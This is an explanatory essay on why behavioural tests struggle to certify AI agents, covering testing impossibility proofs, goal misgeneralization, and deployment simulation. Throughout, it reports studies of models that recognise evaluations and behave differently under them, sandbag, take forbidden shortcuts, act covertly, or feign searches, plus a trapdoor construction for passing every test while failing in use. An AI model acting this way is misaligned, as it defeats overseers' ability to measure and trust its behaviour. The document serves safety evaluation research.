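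These experiments used models that are now small and old, but work on emergent misalignment shows a similar problem in much larger language models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The code examples fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to behave badly in general. A test of only programming tasks might not distinguish the two rules.

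Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to make training settle on the narrow rule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. A version that fitted the financial examples equally well but behaved much better elsewhere would have suggested a narrower solution, but they found no strong case of this. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow examples, the more harmful its other answers became.

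The search over training schedules covered only one model and one dataset, and language models graded the answers, so it does not rule out training that reaches a narrow solution. The damage was uneven. In one comparison, average harmlessness scores for individual questions ranged from 73 to 99, so a developer who checked only a few unrelated questions could miss the damage.

Zhang and colleagues also found some evidence that internal structure is linked to generalisation. The model's activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. Part of what determined where the harm would spread was therefore already present in the model, but this method left a large part unexplained.

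### Why an evaluator can miss a block of failures

The theorem by Wu and colleagues about the limits of finite testing, mentioned earlier, has a short proof. Suppose that a system accepts inputs of n bits, and an evaluator wants to estimate how many of the 2ⁿ possible inputs make it fail. She may run T tests and choose each one after seeing the earlier results. Her estimate must be within M of the true number at least two times in three, whatever the system is. Wu and colleagues show that this is impossible if

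T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

The proof sets her a problem with two possible systems:

1. Toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, give her a system that never fails. If it lands tails, pick a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at random and give her a system that fails on exactly those inputs. The block may run on from the last input to the first.
2. Suppose first that she follows a fixed strategy. As long as she sees no failure, her next test is determined in advance. There is therefore a fixed list of at most T inputs that she will try if every test passes.
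3. The chance that the block contains any one input on her list is (2M + 1)/2ⁿ. The chance that it contains at least one of them is at most T times as large, which is no more than 1/4.
4. If there is a block, she therefore misses it with probability at least 3/4. She then sees only passes, just as she would with the perfect system, and must give the same estimate.
5. The true number of failures is 0 for one system and 2M + 1 for the other. No estimate is within M of both. If hers is wrong for the perfect system, she errs with probability at least 1/2. Otherwise it is wrong whenever there is a block that she misses, which has probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.
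6. Either way she errs more than one time in three. Choosing her tests at random does not help, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones, each of which errs at least 3/8 of the time on average.

For 64-bit inputs and a tolerance of a million errors, T can be as large as 2⁶² divided by 2,000,001, or about 2.3 trillion. An evaluator who runs that many tests can still miss the failing block.

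Knowing that the system is simple does not help her. A circuit can check whether an input is in the block with two comparisons, one against the block's first number and one against its last. Those two 64-bit numbers describe the whole fault, which is the only unknown part of the system. She can ask trillions of yes-or-no questions and still not find those 128 bits.

This result is consistent with the guarantee for held-out tests. If tasks in use were spread evenly over all 64-bit inputs, the block would cause about one failure in nine trillion tasks. At a million tasks a day, the first failure would take about 25,000 years on average. But real tasks are not spread evenly. If the block contained the inputs that one customer sends every morning, the agent would fail every day. An attacker who found the block could cause failures at will.

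### How knowledge of the system can replace tests

Wu and colleagues also give an example in which a few tests are enough. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the input bits in a particular set are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the evaluator knows that the system computes some parity function, but not whether it uses the right set of bits.

If a system computes the parity of the wrong set of bits, at least one bit is in its set or the correct set but not both. Flipping that bit changes only one of the two answers, the system's or the correct one. All inputs can therefore be grouped into pairs that differ only in that bit, and the system is right on exactly one input in each pair. It is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so it passes 20 random tests with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

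There are 2⁶⁴ parity functions of 64 bits, so the evaluator's advantage doesn't come from having few candidates. It comes from knowing that a parity function cannot be slightly wrong. More generally, suppose she knows that every wrong rule the system might follow fails on at least a share g of the test inputs. A wrong rule then passes k independent tests with probability at most

(1 − g)ᵏ

For parity functions, g is 1/2, and for the hidden block it is about one in nine trillion. If the coding company somehow knew that g was at least one in 1,000 for every unsafe agent its training could produce, its 3,000 clean tasks would let it claim with 95% confidence that the agent was not unsafe at all, even on kinds of task absent from the test. Without that knowledge, it can claim with the same confidence only that the agent fails at most once in 1,000 test tasks.

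Knowledge of the model class can therefore replace exhaustive testing, much as knowing how customers' tasks overlap let one pool of tests serve several customers. But the company would have to justify that knowledge. The folder rule never fails on the original test, so g is zero for that test if training can produce such a rule. The CoinRun agents show that training can produce rules like it. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks but have not proved that it does. The theorem also does not specify whether useful knowledge of a model might come from how developers trained it or from inspecting it.

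### Does training favour the intended rule?

One reply is that a randomly placed block of failures is an unrealistic worst case, because training does not produce rules at random. If training tends to produce simple rules, it should be unlikely to produce a system that fails only on two million arbitrary inputs, since that exception would make the rule more complex without improving its fit to the data.

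A theory of Bayesian learning that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe gives this reply some support. The theory assigns each rule a complexity λ, which is lower if a broad range of nearby weight settings implement the rule about equally well. Suppose that a simple rule has a complexity lower by Δλ than a more accurate rival's, and an average loss higher by Δℓ on each example. After n examples, ignoring smaller terms, the odds in favour of the simple rule satisfy

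log(odds) ≈ Δλ · log n − Δℓ · n

The first term rewards simplicity and the second penalises errors. If Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.001, a Bayesian learner favours the simpler, less accurate rule until it has seen about 117,000 examples, then switches to the more accurate one.

If both rules fit the data equally well, Δℓ is zero and the switch never happens. The odds in favour of the simpler rule then grow as n to the power Δλ, so more data from the same source strengthen the preference for it. If checking a file's folder is simpler than working out what the user has approved, then by this theory a million more training tasks in which the two always agree would strengthen the preference for the wrong rule.

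Neural networks do not learn exactly as a Bayesian would. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Training moved first towards a simpler solution and later towards a more complex one, as the theory would suggest. This supports the comparison with Bayesian learning in one setting, but does not establish that large models follow the same formula.

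The simplicity reply is therefore a reasonable answer to the hidden block, but it is much less reassuring about rules that are both simple and wrong. "Move right" fits the original CoinRun levels just as well as "go to the coin", and Langosco and colleagues think it was easier to learn. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. It had learned to go by colour, but going by shape would have fitted the training data equally well, so the data did not determine which the designers meant.

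Zhang and colleagues report a related finding by other researchers that training reaches the broad form of misalignment more easily than the narrow form. The 100 BERT models show a different weakness in the reply, because any preference for simplicity in their training was too weak to make them agree about sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that intended behaviour will often be more complex than a shortcut, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions that the shortcut can ignore. This is plausible for the coding agent, since users express approval in many ways. But a preference for simple rules can also help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last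 20% of the level went on to find it anywhere. They could have learned to seek the coin only near the end, but they learned the more general rule. Once the data had ruled out the obvious shortcut, the preference for simple rules favoured the intended one. To use this deliberately, developers have to know which shortcuts to rule out.

### Tests that separate rival rules

The other reply is that assessors should design better behavioural tests. According to *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), a test identifies a property of an agent only if any two agents that differ in that property get different results.

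In one of their examples, two agents are asked to fix a bug. The first writes special code for the cases in the test suite, and the second repairs the underlying fault. Both pass every test. An assessor who also examines their changes, such as how much code they added and how they structured it, may be able to tell the agents apart. This is still behavioural testing, because the changes are part of the agents' output.

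The CoinRun experiments show how well a discriminating test can work. Three rules make the same predictions in ordinary levels but differ when the level changes:

| Rule | Ordinary level | Coin moved elsewhere | End wall that the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | reaches the end | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| Go to the end wall | reaches the end | passes the coin and goes to the wall | stops at the wall |
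| Move right | reaches the end | passes the coin and goes to the wall | continues through the wall |

A million ordinary levels would provide no evidence about which rule the agent follows. Moving the coin showed that the agent was generally not seeking it, but could not distinguish between the other two rules. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, which rules out "go to the end wall". These few trials were enough because the two rules predict different behaviour in each one.

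Langosco and colleagues had to think of the possibility that the agent was heading for the end wall before they could test it. They got a clue from the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. A behavioural test then showed that the agent's actions did not follow the wall rule. The agent may still follow some more complicated rule that agrees with "move right" in all the levels the researchers tried, and they acknowledge that other goals might explain its behaviour.

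An assessor can vary many features at once instead of trying to guess each rival rule. Cherep and colleagues altered the prices, ratings and other features of products on shopping websites to measure how each affected an agent's choices. The coding company could do the same with its files by choosing the folder and the user's approval independently at random. The folder rule would then fail half the tasks on average, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 in a row, the same as a wrong parity function.

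This works well for rules that depend on one feature, as long as the feature is on the assessor's list. If she varies folders and approvals but every approved file in her tests is also small, an agent that deletes small files will pass. Rules that depend on a combination of features are harder to detect. With 20 features that each take one of two values at random, an agent that fails only for one particular combination of all 20 values fails about one task in a million, and a test of 3,000 tasks has a 99.7% chance of missing the failure.

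Retraining can suggest rival rules that nobody has thought of. The company could repeat the last stage of training with several random seeds and look for tasks on which the resulting agents disagree. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of their ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary images and on 51% of images that showed the same categories of object in unusual settings. Such disagreement points to behaviour that the training data did not determine. Comparing retrained agents would not have exposed the CoinRun agents' mistake, though, because they all made it.

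Cherep and colleagues accept that assessors must discover which properties to test, and propose re-examining agents already in use to find new ones. They regard interpretability as complementary, since assessors can use it to investigate what produces a pattern found in a behavioural test. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that trial and error will not be enough for advanced systems. They compare AI with steam engines, which engineers first built largely by tinkering but could not operate safely at extreme pressures and temperatures without a theory of heat. The comparison makes it plausible that theory will matter when systems operate far outside familiar conditions, but it does not show where careful testing stops being enough.

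Discriminating tests give a company good evidence against a rival rule if the company can name the rule and vary the features it depends on. Some features, such as whether the agent is being tested, are much harder to vary than a coin's position or a file's folder. An assessor can make a test resemble real use, but it remains a test, and an agent that can tell the difference may behave differently.

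## When behaviour depends on being tested

Sampling works only if the agent handles a task the same way in a test as in real use. An agent that responds to signs of testing may ask before deleting a file in a test but delete it without asking when given the same request in real use. The company could then match the mix of real tasks perfectly, run as many tests as it liked, and still measure the wrong failure rate.

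An agent can behave this way without any intention to deceive, or even any concept of a test. Suppose the trainers penalised unauthorised deletions only in newly created projects, because those were easiest to set up. The agent may learn to be careful in new projects and careless in old ones. If the company's test projects are also new, the agent will pass every test and then delete files from customers' older projects.

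In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) simulates such an agent. Each agent in the simulation has to reach a goal on a grid that contains deadly lava. The bridge always has visible guardrails in the test layouts but has none in half of the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut elsewhere to save steps. In 100,000 test episodes each, both failed less than 0.01% of the time. In the deployment layouts, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The second agent follows a fixed rule about guardrails and has no aim of fooling anyone. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes this behaviour, in which an agent uses the cue to switch between objectives, from fragility, in which an agent relies on the cue and simply fails without it. A third agent is fragile because it needs the guardrails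 to find its way. The two kinds of dependence look the same in the test.

### How far a clean test can mislead

The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong an estimate of deployment risk can be in such cases. It compares a safe agent with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on tasks with a particular feature, the trigger. The trigger appears in a share ε of test tasks and a share δ of real ones. On tasks with the trigger, the unsafe agent's failure rate is higher by L. An evaluator runs m independent tests, sees only the agent's behaviour, and estimates its deployment risk. For simplicity, suppose the safe agent never fails.

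1. The safe agent's risk in use is 0, and the unsafe agent's is δL.
2. The probability that none of the m tests contains the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. Let a coin toss decide which agent the evaluator receives. If no test contains the trigger, she would see the same results from either agent, so she can only guess which one she has. She is therefore wrong with probability at least ½(1 − ε)ᵐ.
4. Her estimate of the risk amounts to such a guess. An estimate below the midpoint, δL/2, points to the safe agent, and one above it points to the unsafe agent. An estimate that points to the wrong agent is off by at least δL/2.
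5. Multiplying the two gives a lower limit on her average error over both agents. For at least one of them, her expected error must be that large:

E|R̂ − R| ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the trigger appears in one test task in 20,000 and in half of all real tasks, and the unsafe agent makes an unauthorised deletion whenever it meets the trigger. Then ε is 0.00005, δ is 0.5 and L is 1. With 3,000 tests, there is an 86% chance that none contains the trigger, and the bound is 0.108. Whatever method the evaluator uses, her estimate for one of the two agents will be off by almost 11 percentage points on average, or about 108,000 unauthorised deletions a day. If no test produces an unauthorised deletion, the usual estimate is a risk of about zero, which for the unsafe agent would be too low by 500,000 deletions a day.

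The bound is also loose. When no test contains the trigger, the evaluator must give the same estimate for both agents, and its errors for the two add up to at least 0.5. Using that fact instead of the midpoint doubles the bound to about 0.215.

More tests help only if some contain the trigger. With 60,000 tests, the paper's bound falls to about 0.006. But if the trigger never appears in a test, ε is zero and the bound stays at 0.125 however many tests the evaluator runs.

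The proof doesn't require the trigger to be related to testing. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its makers seldom tested in snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. The problem is the lack of overlap between testing and use, which makes importance weighting fail. Here a triggered task would carry a weight of 10,000. A tester who realises that snow matters can test in snow, but if the trigger is a sign of real use, she can include it only by making the test look like real use to the agent.

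### Evaluators who choose their own queries

Srivastava also gives a bound for evaluators who choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, and who need not keep to the test distribution:

E|R̂ − R| ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same ε, L and number of tests, this comes to about 0.00001, about 10,000 times smaller than the first bound. Most of the difference arises because the unsafe agent does less harm in this example, rather than because the evaluator can choose queries. The proof puts each possible input into the trigger set at random, with probability ε, in such a way that earlier answers give no clue about the next input. Every query therefore has the same small chance of hitting the trigger, and 3,000 queries have at most a 15% chance of finding it. But a real task also has, on average, only a probability ε of containing the trigger, so the unsafe agent makes about 50 unauthorised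 deletions a day instead of 500,000. This makes the evaluator's possible error much smaller.

A proof that an evaluator can miss a large danger even when she chooses her queries must show that real tasks set off the trigger far more often than any query she can devise. Srivastava remarks that the random construction cannot produce this large gap, which arises from limits on computation. The theorem that does produce it uses trapdoor one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever controls deployment holds the key and uses it to mark every real task in a way the model can detect. An evaluator without the key has a negligible chance of producing a marked task in any feasible amount of time, so the model can fail on every real task and still pass practically all of her tests.

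This result depends on the assumptions that such functions exist, which nobody has proved, and that the evaluator cannot compute the function even in the easy direction. If she could compute it, according to the paper, she could make marked tasks herself and the result would no longer hold.

The secrecy seems to matter more than the cryptography. If every real task carried the same 64-bit code and the evaluator did not know it, the probability of finding it in 3,000 guesses would be below one in a quadrillion, and this bound relies on no unproven assumption. Srivastava's remark holds for the random construction, in which the distribution of real tasks does not depend on the trigger. In general, a large gap does not require cryptography, but it does require that the evaluator cannot obtain real tasks. An outside assessor may be unable to obtain them, but the coding company can copy them from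 its own traffic.

Srivastava also states that these are worst-case models and that the bounds do not imply that ordinary training produces such models. Another theorem covers evaluators with white-box access.

### Agents that a test cannot tell apart

Santos-Grueiro's theorem, also in a preprint, asks whether test results can identify which rule an agent follows. A test can produce only a finite set of interaction histories, H_E. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action, given the history so far and a signal z that carries some information about whether a test is under way. The theorem makes three assumptions:

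1. The evaluator sees behaviour only on histories in H_E.
2. The possible agents include some whose actions depend on z.
3. Two of the possible agents act identically on H_E and differently elsewhere.

It concludes that no behavioural test limited to H_E can tell those two agents apart. In the proof, the probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's steps and the agent's steps, averaged over the values of z that occur in the test. The agent's steps have the same probabilities for both agents, so each transcript has the same probability for both agents, and so any score computed from the transcripts has the same distribution.

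The third assumption already contains nearly all of this conclusion. A test can't distinguish two agents that act identically throughout it, whether or not either of them responds to z. The agent that checked a file's folder instead of the user's approval satisfies the third assumption without any signal that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative, not a universal impossibility result. The theorem can't establish whether training produces the second agent, which is the substantive question.

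The theorem also concerns identifying an agent, which is more demanding than certifying it. Two agents might differ only on a request that no user will ever send. No test in H_E could identify which of them the company had, but the company could still certify a maximum failure rate that was true of both. The difference threatens a certificate only if it affects tasks that arise in use.

A second result in the paper is more useful to a tester. It limits how differently an agent can behave in tests and in use, given how much information it has about which is which. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, and I is the information in nats (a unit like the bit) that everything the agent observes gives about the setting, then

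V ≤ √(2I)

This assumes that the calculation weights tests and real tasks equally. If the best possible guess from the agent's observations identifies the setting correctly 51% of the time, I is about 0.0002 and V is at most 0.02. As in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, the failure rate could still be two percentage points higher in use than in tests, which is 20 times the maximum failure rate the company wants to certify.

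To show that agents of this kind can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to give one harmless label when told in its instructions that it was being tested and another when told that it was deployed. The model gave the intended label every time on new prompts with the same wording, but when Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the wording, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave neither label in about two-thirds of the 2,880 cases and the deployment label in only one. The model had learned to respond to particular wording rather than to the general idea of a test.

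Santos-Grueiro takes the demonstration as evidence against the reply that training favours simple rules and so would avoid a rule that depends on whether the model is being tested. The evidence is weak, because the training examples directly rewarded that dependence. A preference for simplicity could still prevent such a rule where nothing in the data rewards it. The dependence would also be easy to detect, since anyone who ran the model with the deployment announcement would see the other label.

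Hubinger and colleagues had already trained deceptive language models for research in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Srivastava cites as a concrete case of the problem. This work shows that developers can build models that behave well only under certain conditions. Whether ordinary models behave differently in tests is an empirical question, which researchers have approached by first asking whether models can recognise tests.

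### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

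Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They chose the questions that worked best for each model, because a fixed set had underestimated some models by up to 0.08. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are more likely to understate than overstate what current models can do.

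The measurement has weaknesses. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed came from which model wrote the responses, a factor that should be irrelevant. They also assume that models answer honestly. A model that hid its ability would get a low score, and nobody has tested for this.

OpenAI compared tests with its own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used three measures on GPT-5.2:

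| Measure | Real ChatGPT conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's written reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The written reasoning considers how overseers will check or judge the model | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

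The first row suggests that recognising traditional tests takes little skill. The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

Models recognise tests far more often than they mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested the honesty of six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models mentioned being tested in fewer than 5% of responses in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning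 Models* (2026) also found very few mentions among leading models, but warns that models may be aware without writing it down and that researchers often see only part of their reasoning. A low rate of mentions is therefore poor evidence that a model did not recognise a test.

Heidari and colleagues cite a case, recorded in an Anthropic document, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being evaluated.

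### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's recognition that it is being tested threatens certification only if that recognition, or the cues that prompt it, changes what the model does. A researcher can check this by keeping the task fixed and changing only the cue.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. Adding one line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, picked because it seemed likely to be revealing, and its author calls the findings very tentative. If the effect is real, a tester who announced the test would have underestimated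 the cheating rate of Fable 5.2 by a factor of about five.

A larger comparison found the opposite error. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respect warnings they encounter while working. The study compared a safety test with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

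Success seems to have depended most on what the models thought the test was about. When a model correctly inferred in its reasoning that the test was about respecting warnings, the success rate was 61.3%. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, the rate was 22.8%, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample. The comparison also doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the failures, but it does undermine the assumption that a model that recognises a test will always look safer than it is.

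Earlier evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that one group changed how often a model acted covertly by inserting or removing thoughts about testing in its written reasoning, while a second group found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites both studies that link spontaneous mentions of testing with more refusals and inflated safety scores and experiments that alter a model's internal representation of being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) concludes that awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

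When a model's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested, it is hard to judge whether safety training has worked. OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that part of this drop may come from the models getting better at recognising tests. No one can tell from the test results alone how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

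Awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the system card (the document that reports the model's safety tests) cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to obtain these figures, so a purely behavioural test could not have produced the same measurement. Cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether to revise the measured rate of misbehaviour up or down.

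Models may also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that sandbagging is possible and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

### Making tests more realistic

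The obvious remedy is to remove the cues that a system is being tested. According to Business Standard, Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on transcripts of real internal use and runs them on realistic infrastructure. Anthropic does not consider this enough, partly because its imperfect measures of awareness may miss cases where a model recognises a test.

Tests also have to become more realistic with each generation of models. Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that each generation is better than the last at detecting tests from inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular action. A company therefore can't assume that a test it validated on last year's agent is still realistic enough for this year's.

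### Building tests from real use

Williams and colleagues test a new model on users' conversations with an earlier model, so they don't need to write scenarios. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. An automated grader then counts various kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates serve as forecasts of how often the new model will misbehave after release. The coding company could do the equivalent by replaying last month's real tasks with the new agent.

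This largely solved the problem of models recognising tests in ordinary chat. On all three measures in the table, rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model would be continuing another model's. Li and colleagues found that replacing as many as nine of the last messages did not remove the traces of the model that wrote the rest.

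The method is harder to apply to agents, because their next step depends on what their tools return. Testers cannot run the new agent on live systems, since it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to imitate the tools, in a study of about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases at first. When the second model also had the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

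That is impressive, but it shows only that one judge could not tell the difference. GPT-5.5, a newer model than the judge, produced the simulated continuations. The company needs a limit on how well the best possible detector could perform to apply Santos-Grueiro's bound, and one judge's failure does not establish that limit.

### Comparing behaviour before and after release

Williams and colleagues also checked their forecasts against what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the held-out data from real use, although they had updated the method after the release. They made the same comparison in retrospect for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

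A method can get a high correlation just by separating common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones. A harder standard is to beat the naive forecast that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, simulation beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It beat the forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where forecasting matters most. Across all three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

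The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

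Outside assessors usually have no access to private traffic. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. With this substitute, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and 63.9% of the predictions about which of two models would behave better were correct. The approach is useful as a rough guide, but they tested it only on chat.

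Tests based on real conversations can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. New abilities can also cause failures that no old conversation would reveal.

Checking real tasks after the agent completes them avoids the need to make tests realistic, because the agent acts before anyone chooses which tasks to examine. If the company selects 3,000 of a day's million tasks at random and finds no unauthorised deletion, it can again claim with 95% confidence that the agent failed on at most about one task in 1,000 that day. The claim holds however well the agent recognises tests. A small trial release would also have exposed the unsafe agent in the example for Srivastava's bound almost immediately, because that agent fails on half of all real tasks.

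But by the time the company finds a deletion this way, the agent has already deleted someone's files. The claim also covers only the period the company sampled, and an agent could respond to something that appears later, such as a new tool or a new kind of customer. The claim further assumes that the agent behaves the same whether or not the company is recording its actions. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's report warns that models may know more about how developers monitor them than researchers believe, which would reduce confidence that the models cannot exploit gaps in the monitoring.

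## What evidence from inside the model adds

To make a claim about untested tasks before release, the coding company needs a reason to expect the agent to treat them as it treated the tested ones. Inspecting the model might supply one by showing, for instance, that the decision to delete a file depends on the user's approval and not on the folder, or that signs of being tested do not affect the decision.

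Most work on this question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network and how they produce its behaviour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for addressing the dangerous failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

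### What each method could supply

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one that detects whether a user approved a deletion, the company would take four steps:

1. It runs the agent on tasks where it knows whether the user approved, and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, a.
2. It fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·a + b is high when the user approved and low otherwise.
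3. It checks the scores on labelled tasks that it held out.
4. It computes the score on new tasks that nobody has labelled.

If the probe works, the activations contain information about approval. The agent may still ignore that information and go by the folder.

The company can intervene on the agent's activations to test whether the agent uses information about the user's approval when deciding whether to delete a file. It runs the agent on two versions of a task that differ only in whether the user approved, and subtracts the activations without approval from those with approval. It then adds the difference to the activations on a task where the user did not approve. If the agent now deletes the file, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the company has evidence that this part of the activations influences the decision, but only on the tasks it tried.

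Circuit analysis aims to explain the whole route from input to decision. Researchers identify the components that detect the user's approval, those that pass that information on and those that produce the delete command. They then disable the rest of the network to see whether the behaviour survives. If the same few components control deletions in every kind of task the company has tried, the company has some reason to expect that they will also control deletions in a new kind of task. However, a component that was inactive in all the earlier tasks, such as one that responds to a full disk, could take over in the new one.

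A proof from the weights would remove that doubt, because it covers every input in a stated set, including those that activate unfamiliar components. A program could produce such a proof for the small file-scoring network described earlier. For larger networks, the calculation usually takes too long or gives a bound too loose to be useful, unless someone understands the network well enough to simplify it.

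### Detecting deception and hidden objectives

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained the probes on simple material, such as responses the model gave when told to be honest or dishonest, then tested them in more realistic settings, where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, where 1 is a perfect score. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

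This is good evidence that a probe can work on material unlike its training data. But if the coding agent deceived its user in 100 of a day's million tasks, at those rates the probe would flag 95 to 99 of those 100 along with about 10,000 honest tasks. Only about one flagged task in 100 would involve deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider their probe's performance too weak for a robust defence.

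The probe's error rates also come from a test, so they depend on the same premises as the agent's failure rate. To measure how many deceptive responses the probe caught, the researchers had to know which responses were deceptive, and they knew because they had set up the situations. Deception that arises in use may look different inside the model, and the error rates may then not apply to it.

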